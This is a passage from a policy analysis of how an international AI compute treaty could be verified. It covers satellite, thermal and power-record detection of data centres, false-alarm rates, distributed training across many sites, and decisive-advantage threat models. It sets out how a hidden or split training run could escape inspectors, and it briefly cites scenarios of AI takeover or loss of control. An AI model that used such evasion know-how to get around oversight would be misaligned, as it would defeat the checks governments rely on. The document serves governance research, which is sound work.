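Data may become a limit on efficiency gains. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are better selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can improve the data only so much. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration in AI-driven progress but probably not prevent it. A shortage would affect frontier runs more than threshold-level runs, because a developer reproducing an old capability can use existing data and models.

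The compute that researchers need for experiments may matter more. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. About half would have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s, and about half with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. Nine needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

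Counting innovations does not show how much each one contributed, and the missing half might include the most valuable. But the experiments in the original paper on the transformer, the most valuable innovation of all, took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on hardware with less than a tenth of an H100's speed. A method discovered on a single machine can still have benefits that grow with scale.

Barnett counted only published successes, so research used more compute than this count shows, because it also included failures and large-scale checks. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the FLOP behind each one grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A researcher who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, cited by Epoch AI, said that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. Checking them takes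 large experiments, which a treaty could restrict.

That raises the possibility that a cap on training would slow algorithmic progress too, as the MIT researchers suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until developers get more compute, so a treaty that froze T would soon freeze capability. But the paper also offers another explanation for the MIT result. Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, a permanent cap would give them a reason to look for methods that work in small runs, and Barnett likewise thinks strict caps could push research in that direction. An agreement could therefore speed up the efficiency gains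 that would undermine it, though the size of this effect is hard to estimate from past data.

Developers are also keeping more of their methods secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers use compute up to 61 times more efficiently than the typical small developer, so a violator without access to a leading company's methods might need a much larger run. Secrecy also hinders inspectors, because a treaty body that does not know the most efficient existing method cannot tell how low to set its compute threshold.

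### Could anyone verify a ban on research?

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programs. Inspectors would also confirm that developers used only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows. A novel algorithm in such a run would be evidence of forbidden research.

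Publication would be the easiest part of efficiency research to police, because papers and released code are public. If researchers stopped publishing efficient training methods, small groups and most states would have to develop their own, which could slow the spread of threshold-level runs considerably. A ban on publication alone might be worthwhile, even if states suspected each other of continuing the research in private.

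Secret research by a state would be much harder to detect. Half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, and MIRI's draft leaves clusters of 16 unmonitored, so a chip registry would miss such work. Inspectors can also check only the runs they know about against the list of approved methods, and a state that developed a better method in secret would presumably use it in a secret run.

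Inspectors would then depend on people, but a few researchers with a few chips could achieve a lot, and their government might protect them. Nuclear research, one of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, involves controlled materials that inspectors can look for, whereas an algorithm is a few pages of text.

Research would be easier to detect if experiments keep getting larger. A project that needed 1,000 H100s would be about 60 times MIRI's cluster limit, so it would have to run in a monitored facility or risk being discovered as an illegal cluster. If AI systems did most of the research, there would be fewer people to interview, but running large numbers of these systems would require many chips. A chip registry might reveal an automated research program of that size, though not one the size of Prime Intellect's contest.

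## How small a data center can remote sensing and power records find?

If training runs keep shrinking, a verifier needs to know the smallest data center that outsiders can detect. The best published estimate comes from *How to Catch a GPU*, which concludes that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW and might miss smaller ones, assuming nobody has tried to hide them. A 10 MW site full of H100s could perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. On the same assumptions, a run at California's threshold would need about 38 MW, well above the 10 MW mark, while runs at the EU's threshold (about 4 MW) and MIRI's limit (0.4 MW) would fall below it.

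Other researchers are more cautious. FAS limits its study of satellite images to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and Epoch AI warns that its catalog of large campuses may be missing many sites under 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of AI computing. The estimates range from 10 to 100 MW partly because recognising a data center in an image is a different task from searching for one. An analyst may well recognise a 20 MW data center in an image, but somebody first has to pick that image out of all the images of a country.

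### Optical images

An optical satellite records reflected sunlight, so its images resemble ordinary photographs. According to FAS, analysts need pixels of 50 centimetres or smaller to identify the main features of a data center, and smaller than 30 centimetres to make out the fans on an air-cooled chiller. Cooling equipment makes a large campus recognizable, but it looks more ordinary at smaller sites. The table's figures come from *How to Catch a GPU*, which takes the counts from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

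| Power | Typical cooling | Ordinary sites with a similar load | Data centers worldwide above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Paper mills, chemical plants, university campuses | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration | 10,000 to 30,000 |

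A 10 MW data center needs a lot of cooling equipment for the size of its building. The computers fit in about 2,000 square metres, but the site needs cooling equipment of a type that makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Because the country has millions of commercial buildings, many smaller ones still have towers, so analysts would also have to judge the size of the towers. A 1 MW data center uses the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW data center fits in a 12-metre container.

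The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate, since a classifier that could find half of all such sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier would detect a 4 MW site.

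Analysts can mistake warehouses for data centers. FAS suggests that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, but a substation next door can make it look like a data center even if the substation serves another customer. Clouds also delay images of rainy regions.

FAS describes automated detection of data centers as "primarily conceptual". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* gives a more optimistic assessment, that machine learning could improve the search, as it has in nuclear monitoring. FAS gives image prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so imaging a country the size of China once would cost at least $140 million. Cost alone would not stop a government from trying, but checking the results would probably be harder than paying for the images.

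### Thermal images and radar

A thermal sensor records the heat that surfaces give off. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat from AI chips is difficult to mask. Until recently, thermal images from satellites were very coarse. Those from Landsat-8 have a resolution of 100 metres, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. A building of 2,000 square metres would cover a fifth of one Landsat pixel but about 160 HotSat-2 pixels.

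At that resolution, an analyst can see which parts of a site are hot. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that the images can reveal which chillers and substations are working, often days or weeks before a site's owner announces its opening. This would help an inspector tell a finished but empty building from a working one. But SatVu sells the images, its customers already know where their data centers are, and it gives no minimum detectable site size.

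*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for steady heat, because AI data centers run day and night. Many other sites also run around the clock. SatVu (2025) used a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, to show what its technology could reveal about a data center. A bitcoin mine also turns a large, constant supply of electricity into heat, so a thermal image is poor evidence that the chips inside are AI chips.

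Each SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometres, so covering a country the size of China would take about 600,000 scenes. Thermal images are therefore more practical for checking a suspicious site than for searching a country. Baker and colleagues likewise think infrared images are most useful when combined with inspections of suspicious sites.

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Analysts already use them with optical images to follow activity at shipyards, as Teague and colleagues describe, and could presumably follow data center construction the same way. This would be most useful in cloudy regions, where optical images have long gaps. But radar measures shape and surface texture rather than heat or electricity, so a data center might be hard to tell from a warehouse once its roof is on. FAS leaves radar to future research,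 and there seems to be no published estimate of the smallest data center radar could identify.

### Power records

Utility records show how much electricity a customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, whereas a data center's load is high and fairly flat. An inspector who knows a site's total consumption can also estimate the most computing it could have done:

maximum FLOP = energy used / energy per FLOP

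Over 100 days, a 10 MW load uses 24 gigawatt-hours, enough for the 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP given above if the site runs H100s at 40% utilization. Newer B200 chips could do about 1.6 times as much computation with the same electricity. Not knowing which chips a site has therefore causes a tolerable error, but it is harder to establish that the electricity was used for AI at all.

A utility would easily notice that it was supplying a 38 MW load, but many lawful facilities draw similar amounts. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) identifies 403 very large data centers in the contiguous United States, which together use 68 to 99 terawatt-hours a year, or about 19 to 28 MW each on average. *How to Catch a GPU* adds 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW. Smelters and chip factories also draw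 large, continuous loads. A 4 MW load would attract even less attention, since it falls between the typical load of a large hospital or cold-storage warehouse and that of a large university campus.

The American count is also a rough check on the older estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. *How to Catch a GPU* describes the 2023 range as a likely undercount because it missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. If most of the 403 American sites are above 10 MW, as their average consumption suggests, the world total today is probably well above 500. The researchers started with a list of candidate sites rather than scanning the whole country from above. They checked each candidate against aerial and satellite images, and excluded or flagged any they could not confirm.

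National electricity statistics are much too coarse to reveal a 38 MW load. Economists have compared China's energy use with its reported growth to judge whether official figures were exaggerated, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes applying the same idea to data centers. But China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of over a million megawatts, so 38 MW would be less than 0.004% of the total. Inspectors would need records for individual customers or substations.

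Grid operators' announcements can provide leads on the largest data centers. Epoch AI has used a 2024 list of new loads from MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, because many of those loads were large data centers. But some lawful data centers now generate their own electricity, so inspectors would need data on fuel and generators as well as utility bills.

### Equipment orders and people

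A data center needs many specialised components besides AI chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' public statements and private records to look for undeclared sites. For example, each chiller at Colossus 2 can handle roughly 1.7 MW, so a 38 MW site would need 23 of them, which is a substantial order. A 4 MW site would need two or three, about as many as a large hospital might buy.

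Customs records could show that a region imports much more equipment than its declared data centers need. One precedent is the US State Department's Blue Lantern program, which checks the buyers of exported American defence equipment before and after shipment. Customs records cover only goods that cross a border, so they would be less useful in a country that makes most of its own equipment.

Tips can help find a data center of any size, and a government could encourage them by paying informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites a 2016 case in which three people shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch paid a $415 million settlement.

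Secrecy by itself is weak evidence of a violation, because many lawful data center projects are secretive too. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that the United States has no public queue of data center projects, and that developers conceal their identities behind holding companies for as long as they can. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) describes eighteen landowners who agreed to sell their property to a company whose name they did not know. One family learned from neighbours that the buyer wanted to build a data center, which suggests that local interviews are worthwhile for inspectors.

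### How many alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when what it is looking for is very rare. Suppose a country has three undeclared AI data centers among 30,000 buildings that look similar, and a detector catches 90% of the real ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would find 2.7 of the three on average, along with about 300 innocent buildings. The share of alarms that are real is:

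real alarms / (real alarms + false alarms) = 2.7 / (2.7 + 300), or about 0.9%

Inspectors would have to visit more than a hundred buildings for each violation they found. The result depends heavily on the number of look-alikes:

| Similar buildings | False alarms at 1% | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300, roughly the upper 2023 estimate of data centers above 10 MW | 13 | 17% |
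| 30,000, the upper estimate above 0.1 MW | 300 | 0.9% |
| 1 million ordinary commercial buildings | 10,000 | 0.03% |

The 1% and 90% are assumptions, and 90% is generous for small sites. Still, inspectors could realistically visit all 16 or so suspects in the first row, but not 300 if they were limited to roughly the three to seven inspections a year discussed in the 1963 test-ban talks. The detector would have to wrongly flag no more than one building in 11,000 for half the alarms among 30,000 buildings to be real.

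If inspectors then checked the 300 false alarms against power records, and this test also had a 1% false-alarm rate, only three would remain, and nearly half of the suspects would be real sites. *How to Catch a GPU* favours combining satellite images with power records for this reason and treats the two as independent, but they are only partly so. A bitcoin mine has both the cooling equipment and the steady load of an AI data center, so both tests could easily flag it. If the second test also flagged half of the false alarms, 150 would remain, and fewer than 2% of the suspects would be real.

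An agreement could reduce the number of look-alikes by requiring owners to declare ordinary data centers and cryptocurrency mines as well as AI sites. Inspectors could then check the declared sites and strike them off the list. This seems manageable at 10 MW, where there may be only one or two thousand such sites in the world, but at 0.1 MW it would mean registering a large part of the economy.

### What nobody has measured

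No public field test appears to have measured how often any of these methods finds data centers of different sizes. The test of Clymer's classifier comes closest, but it did not involve searching a country. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that smaller sites might be detectable with more effort and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect.

The 10 MW figure also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out that a state trying to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 to 100 MW, could keep it undetected, though it considers a site at the top of that range difficult to conceal. A verifier should therefore be much less confident in the 10 MW figure when looking for sites a state is determined to hide than when checking for careless omissions.

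Studies of unusual locations barely change this assessment. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites comparatively unlikely, largely because big training runs need constant hands-on maintenance. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that nearby seismic sensors might help confirm a suspected underground site, but not search for one.

Even with better measurements, governments would have to decide how much risk of missing a site to accept. Daley argues that they must choose how large an undeclared run they need to be able to detect, and with what probability, but for now they would be choosing without reliable detection rates. Daley wants governments, companies and independent scientists to test the methods together before negotiating positions harden, and to publish the uncertainty in their results. Scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear test monitoring, which Daley considers far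 too slow for AI. In a fairly simple first test, analysts could search a region for data centers of 1 to 50 MW whose locations the organisers already knew. The organisers could then count the data centers the analysts missed and the buildings they flagged by mistake.

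## Can one training run be spread over many sites?

Measuring a site by satellite or from its power records can establish the maximum size of a training run only if the run has to stay at that site. Developers have mostly kept their largest runs on one campus because training works best when the chips are close together. But they can also train one model across several sites, which engineers call distributed training. If this works well enough, the size of the largest site no longer limits the size of the largest run.

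Engineers developed these methods because local grids often can't supply several gigawatts to one campus, chips break down, and companies have older chips sitting idle at other sites.

### Why the chips normally need fast links

A developer usually divides a training run by data. Each group of chips holds an identical copy of the model and processes a different part of a batch of text. The group uses its part to calculate a gradient, a list of small corrections with one entry for every parameter. The groups average their gradients, apply the same correction to every copy and start on the next batch. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times, and normally no group can continue until all of them have exchanged gradients.

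The gradient has one value for each of the model's parameters, so each exchange is large. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Over a home connection that uploads at 60 megabits per second, one exchange would take about eight days. The full training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years.

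Links between data centers are much faster than that, but ordinary training across sites needs a lot of bandwidth. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated training a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time with ordinary training, the sites would need a connection of about 324 gigabits per second, over 5,000 times as fast as the home connection.

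### Exchanging changes less often

The simplest remedy is to let each site train alone for a while. In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent), a method that predates today's language models, every site starts from the same model and takes many training steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes they have made:

new shared value = old shared value + average of the sites' changes

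Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00. After 100 steps, one site has moved it to 1.20 and another to 1.10. The average change is 0.15, so both sites continue from 1.15. This differs from ordinary training because, for most of the 100 steps, each site works from a model that lacks the other's updates.

In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind added momentum to the averaging step. If several rounds in a row move a parameter in the same direction, momentum moves it further that way than the latest average alone would. They found that eight groups of chips trained a language model as well as ordinary training did, while communicating 500 times less.

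The table uses a hypothetical run of 10,000 steps on a model with 10 billion parameters to show where the savings come from. It counts only the data that one site sends.

| Method | Exchanges | Size of each | Total sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 32 bits per parameter | 10,000 | 40 gigabytes | 400 terabytes |
| Every 100 steps, 32 bits | 100 | 40 gigabytes | 4 terabytes |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits | 100 | 5 gigabytes | 0.5 terabytes |

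In the last row, developers also round each number to four bits, which loses some precision. They can make up for part of the loss by storing the rounding errors and adding them to the next exchange.

DiLoCo needs a faster link than its hundredfold cut in data would suggest, because it sends all its changes in one burst while the chips wait. In the simulation by Charles and colleagues, synchronizing the sites every 100 steps cut the bandwidth needed for the Llama run only tenfold, to about 34 gigabits per second. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 successor, spreads out the transfer by sending different parts of the model in turn while training continues. Epoch AI reports that this, combined with four-bit numbers, cuts the required bandwidth about 100-fold.

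Both versions still make fast sites wait for slow ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects changes from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the combined result. A site that drops out can rejoin later. The method's main purpose is to cope with chip failures. If each of 1.2 million chips failed once a year, one would fail about every 26 seconds. In a simulation of that case, eight decoupled groups spent 88% of their capacity on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop failed machines and carry on.

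*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The connections ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can roughly provide. In separate tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, from another group and presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, replaces the exact average with an approximate one so that a slow connection disrupts training less.

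All these experiments used far less compute than frontier training runs. The largest comparison in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* used a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). That took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token. The results suggest the method may suit larger runs, since it did better relative to ordinary training as the models grew.

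### Twenty-three sites as one machine

A company with enough money can build faster links between sites instead of reducing the data it sends over them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines whether a developer could assemble a 10 GW training system without finding 10 GW of power in one place. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest American utility, had said that some locations could readily support 1 GW, but that 5 GW would "take some work". Grid operators were taking more than 55 months to process requests for connections of 200 MW or more.

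Epoch AI picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data center beside each one. About 4,800 km of optical fiber would connect the data centers. The system could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, 100 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4.

The sites in this design exchange gradients after every batch, as in ordinary training. Each batch would take a little under five seconds to process, and Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for the exchange. Light in a fiber covers 4,800 km in about 24 milliseconds, so distance is a minor problem. The volume of data is a bigger problem. For the 72-trillion-parameter model Epoch AI assumed, each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about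 $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. In the worst case, the exchanges would add five days to a 100-day run.

This design exists only on paper, and Epoch AI doubts that those plants could spare that much power for data centers. But companies have already split training on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to link its Fairwater campus with others so that they can share training runs.

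Epoch AI still expected developers to prefer a single campus when they could get one. Long links can fail, permits differ from state to state, and a future training method might need more communication than a spread-out system could support. Epoch AI predicted single sites of up to about 1 GW, and clusters of sites for anything over 10 GW. Colossus 2 has already passed 1 GW and Fairwater is due to reach about 2 GW, so developers may put off joining distant sites for longer than Epoch AI expected.

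An inspector could easily detect a system like this. Its smallest site would draw 300 MW, far above the sizes that satellites might miss, and the builders would have to lay thousands of kilometres of cable. It would be much harder to tell that the sites were training one model, because from above they would look the same as 23 campuses working separately. If an agreement capped each site at 1 GW, every site would comply, yet the run would be ten times as large as the largest one possible at a single site under the cap.

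### Training over the ordinary internet

At the other extreme, many small participants can pool their chips over ordinary internet connections. Companies such as Prime Intellect, Pluralis and Nous Research have trained models this way, partly to compete with laboratories that can afford a campus.

Epoch AI reviewed more than 100 papers on training over the internet and found that the compute used in these runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020. That is roughly 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. The largest internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs and would take about five and a half years to catch up if both trends held.

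Epoch AI thinks the methods for spreading a training run over many sites could work at frontier scale, but the bigger problem is finding enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A more generous comparison is with Bitcoin miners, who have about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips and buildings would support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that networks like these are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

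That conclusion applies to companies that have to recruit strangers. A state that already owned the chips would not have that difficulty, so the forecast is a poor guide to what a treaty party could do. It is a better guide to whether volunteers might cross a legal threshold without a large company.

The largest public run of this kind appears to be Covenant-72B, from March 2026 (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026). The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did over the course of the run. An average of about 17 contributed to each round, most of them with a single server of eight Nvidia B200s.

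The participants trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging their changes to the model. They sent only the largest 64 changes in every block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each, and held the rest back for later rounds. This compressed each exchange more than 146-fold. Computing therefore took up about 94.5% of Covenant-72B's training time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size that Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024.

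Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023, scored 65.6% after training on almost twice as many tokens. Llama 2 did better on some other tests, and Covenant-72B probably benefited from newer and cleaner data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading training over many sites. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned in 2026.

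| Yardstick | FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's proposed limit | 10^24 | about 2 |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | about 21 |
| California threshold | 10^26 | about 210 |
| Grok 4, frontier run of 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | about 1,000 |

Under MIRI's draft treaty, Covenant-72B would have been allowed, but only with approval and monitoring. No law now in force would have covered it based on compute alone. If training compute grew 20-fold a year, a successor would pass the EU threshold in the spring of 2027 and California's by the end of that year. Growth this year seems to have been much slower. Epoch AI had already estimated that the largest runs of 2025 used as much as 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and nobody appears to have completed a bigger one in the nine months since Covenant-72B.

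A later project, described in Cruz's *Orion-100B*, trained a 100-billion-parameter model that the company Macrocosmos believes is the largest language model anyone has trained over the open internet. The company stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, so the run used only about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, some 700 times less than Covenant-72B. It is more interesting as a test of a different method, in which each participant held only a slice of the model, rather than all of it as with Covenant-72B, and passed intermediate results to the next. This requires constant communication, but the run still reached about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one data center.

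### What a run loses by spreading out

Distributed training wastes some compute even when the links are fast enough, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by comparing models' prediction error on unseen text. With eight copies, the error was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger models had slightly lower error than ordinarily trained ones, apparently because the momentum step itself improves training.

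The penalty may not keep shrinking as models grow. With four copies, it was about 0.3% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.2% at 4 billion and 0.3% again at 10 billion. The team tuned the two largest models less thoroughly than the others, which might explain the rise.

These small percentages matter because a small improvement in prediction normally takes a lot of extra training. Epoch AI calculates from the same experiments that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase reduces effective compute by the same factor, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as one site to produce an equally good model, and 10,000 sites about six times as much. The last figure extrapolates very far from eight copies. It could be too high, since large models seem to be affected less, or too low, since nobody has published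 a test with anything like that many copies.

A sixfold loss would be expensive for a company competing at the frontier. It matters less to a developer aiming for a fixed capability, because better algorithms would make up for it in about nine months at the central estimate of tenfold a year, or 20 months at threefold. The loss also helps an inspector, because wasted operations count toward a compute threshold, so a distributed run that reaches 10^25 FLOP produces a weaker model than a single-site run of the same size.

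Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, suffers less than some other kinds of training from being spread over many sites. Much of the work is the model attempting problems and a program scoring the attempts. Separate machines can make the attempts with a copy of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't need to synchronize after every update. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 collected attempts from more than 800 participants, and the machines making them used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments should still be able to track who is training frontier models, but warns that a shift to reinforcement learning could make this harder.

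### Adding up the sites

Spreading a training run over many sites would change an inspector's job most for mid-sized runs, such as one of 10^26 FLOP. A satellite search could reliably find such a run at one site but not necessarily at several. The parts of a frontier-scale run would themselves be large campuses, while a 10^25 FLOP run may already escape a satellite search at a single site.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that outsiders could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. That is plausible for runs near today's legal thresholds, but it seems too pessimistic for runs that need gigawatts, unless developers can divide them among far more sites than anyone has tried. In the MIRI study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) judged that limits on site size are insufficient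 by themselves and recommended adding chip tracking and whistleblower programs.

Inspectors would also have to change how they check declared sites. Suppose a state has ten sites with 100,000 H100s each, and an agreement forbids runs of 10^26 FLOP. If every run had to stay at one site, inspectors could rule out a forbidden run over 100 days by verifying just over 71% of each site's computing. But the unverified computing at all ten sites would be enough for almost ten forbidden runs. To rule out a run spread across the sites, inspectors would have to verify about 97% of the state's total computing and combine the records from every site. If the sites were in several countries, the governments would have to share those records with one another or with a common inspectorate.

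## Is the danger a fixed level of capability or the gap to the frontier?

How much an undetected training run matters depends on what would make the resulting model dangerous. The pessimistic case rests on the view that danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, even if somebody else has a better model. The other view is that the main danger is decisive advantage, where one state or company gets so far ahead that nobody can resist it. On that view, only the leader can gain such an advantage, so a secret model well behind the frontier would break an agreement but pose little threat.

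People who test AI models often worry about fixed levels of capability. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI help as a credible concern. The AI Futures Project is more concerned that one group will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. It expects that if companies keep racing and somehow keep control of their AIs, a tiny group could command the world's only superintelligences "for some months" and could choose to take over the world. It also fears that the companies will lose control, which is closer to a fixed-level danger because an AI that nobody can control is a threat no matter who built it.

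Some military risks depend on both a fixed level of capability and the gap to the frontier. In a paper on international security, OpenAI lists "capability thresholds that flip deterrence dynamics" alongside the ways an advantage erodes as technology spreads. One of its examples is AI that speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. If the new sensors could find a rival's missile submarines, the danger would begin at a fixed level of capability but might end once the rival had a countermeasure.

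The two views also imply different violators. A terrorist group could do harm with a fixed level of capability, and rival governments would both want to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls keeping such capabilities from rogue actors a "shared imperative" because no nation can be confident of managing every threat alone. Each government could search its own territory, using police powers that a foreign inspector would lack. But a bid for decisive advantage would probably come from a government or a company it protects, so rival governments could not rely on that government's police.

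### Efficiency gains for leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper training affects both dangers. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training compute:

performance = f(investment)

As algorithms and chips improve, f rises, which has two effects. The access effect is that any given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that any given budget buys better performance, so the largest spender's performance also improves. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) described the same effects earlier for methods that need less data.

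Suppose a capability costs $1 billion in compute when it first appears, and the cost falls 15-fold a year, in line with the central estimate for algorithms and chips combined. A company with $10 million could reach it after about 20 months, and a group with $100,000 after about 3.4 years. By then, $1 billion would buy the original developer 10,000 times as much effective compute as it did at the start, so its lead over the small group would still be 10,000-fold.

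Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first, which gives them time to test their models, warn governments and build defenses before others catch up. For example, a leading model might find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even if the leader's model is only slightly better, the leader can run many more copies of it.

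This calculation assumes that everyone has the same methods and keeps spending the same amount. But the leaders' budgets have grown and they keep many of their methods secret, so their advantage may widen. Their advantage can also shrink if a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and better ones have been little more useful since. If a weapon needs only a certain amount of expertise, a more capable model may likewise add little to the threat, and followers will reach the same ceiling.

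Pilz and colleagues also acknowledge that some dangerous capabilities may first appear in small, specialised models. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, so even MIRI's draft treaty would not restrict it. People can also gain a capability without a training run by using published model weights (parameters). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says there is only a narrow window to prepare for the misuse of models with published weights.

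The leader's head start is useful only if it lasts long enough for others to prepare. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) uses the term "adaptation lag" for safety and governance measures falling behind capabilities and warns that faster AI development could make the lag much worse.

Inspectors can lengthen the head start by keeping others from training the same capability, for as long as they can find the runs. Suppose the capability first appears in a run of 10^27 FLOP, which draws about 380 MW for 100 days. If the power required falls 14-fold a year, the run will drop below 10 MW, roughly the smallest size that satellites reliably detect, in about 17 months. At the slower estimate of 4.2-fold, it will take two and a half years. A good chip registry could let inspectors find the runs for longer. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that restricting access is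 not a permanent solution, but values the time it gives society to become more resilient.

### Patching software

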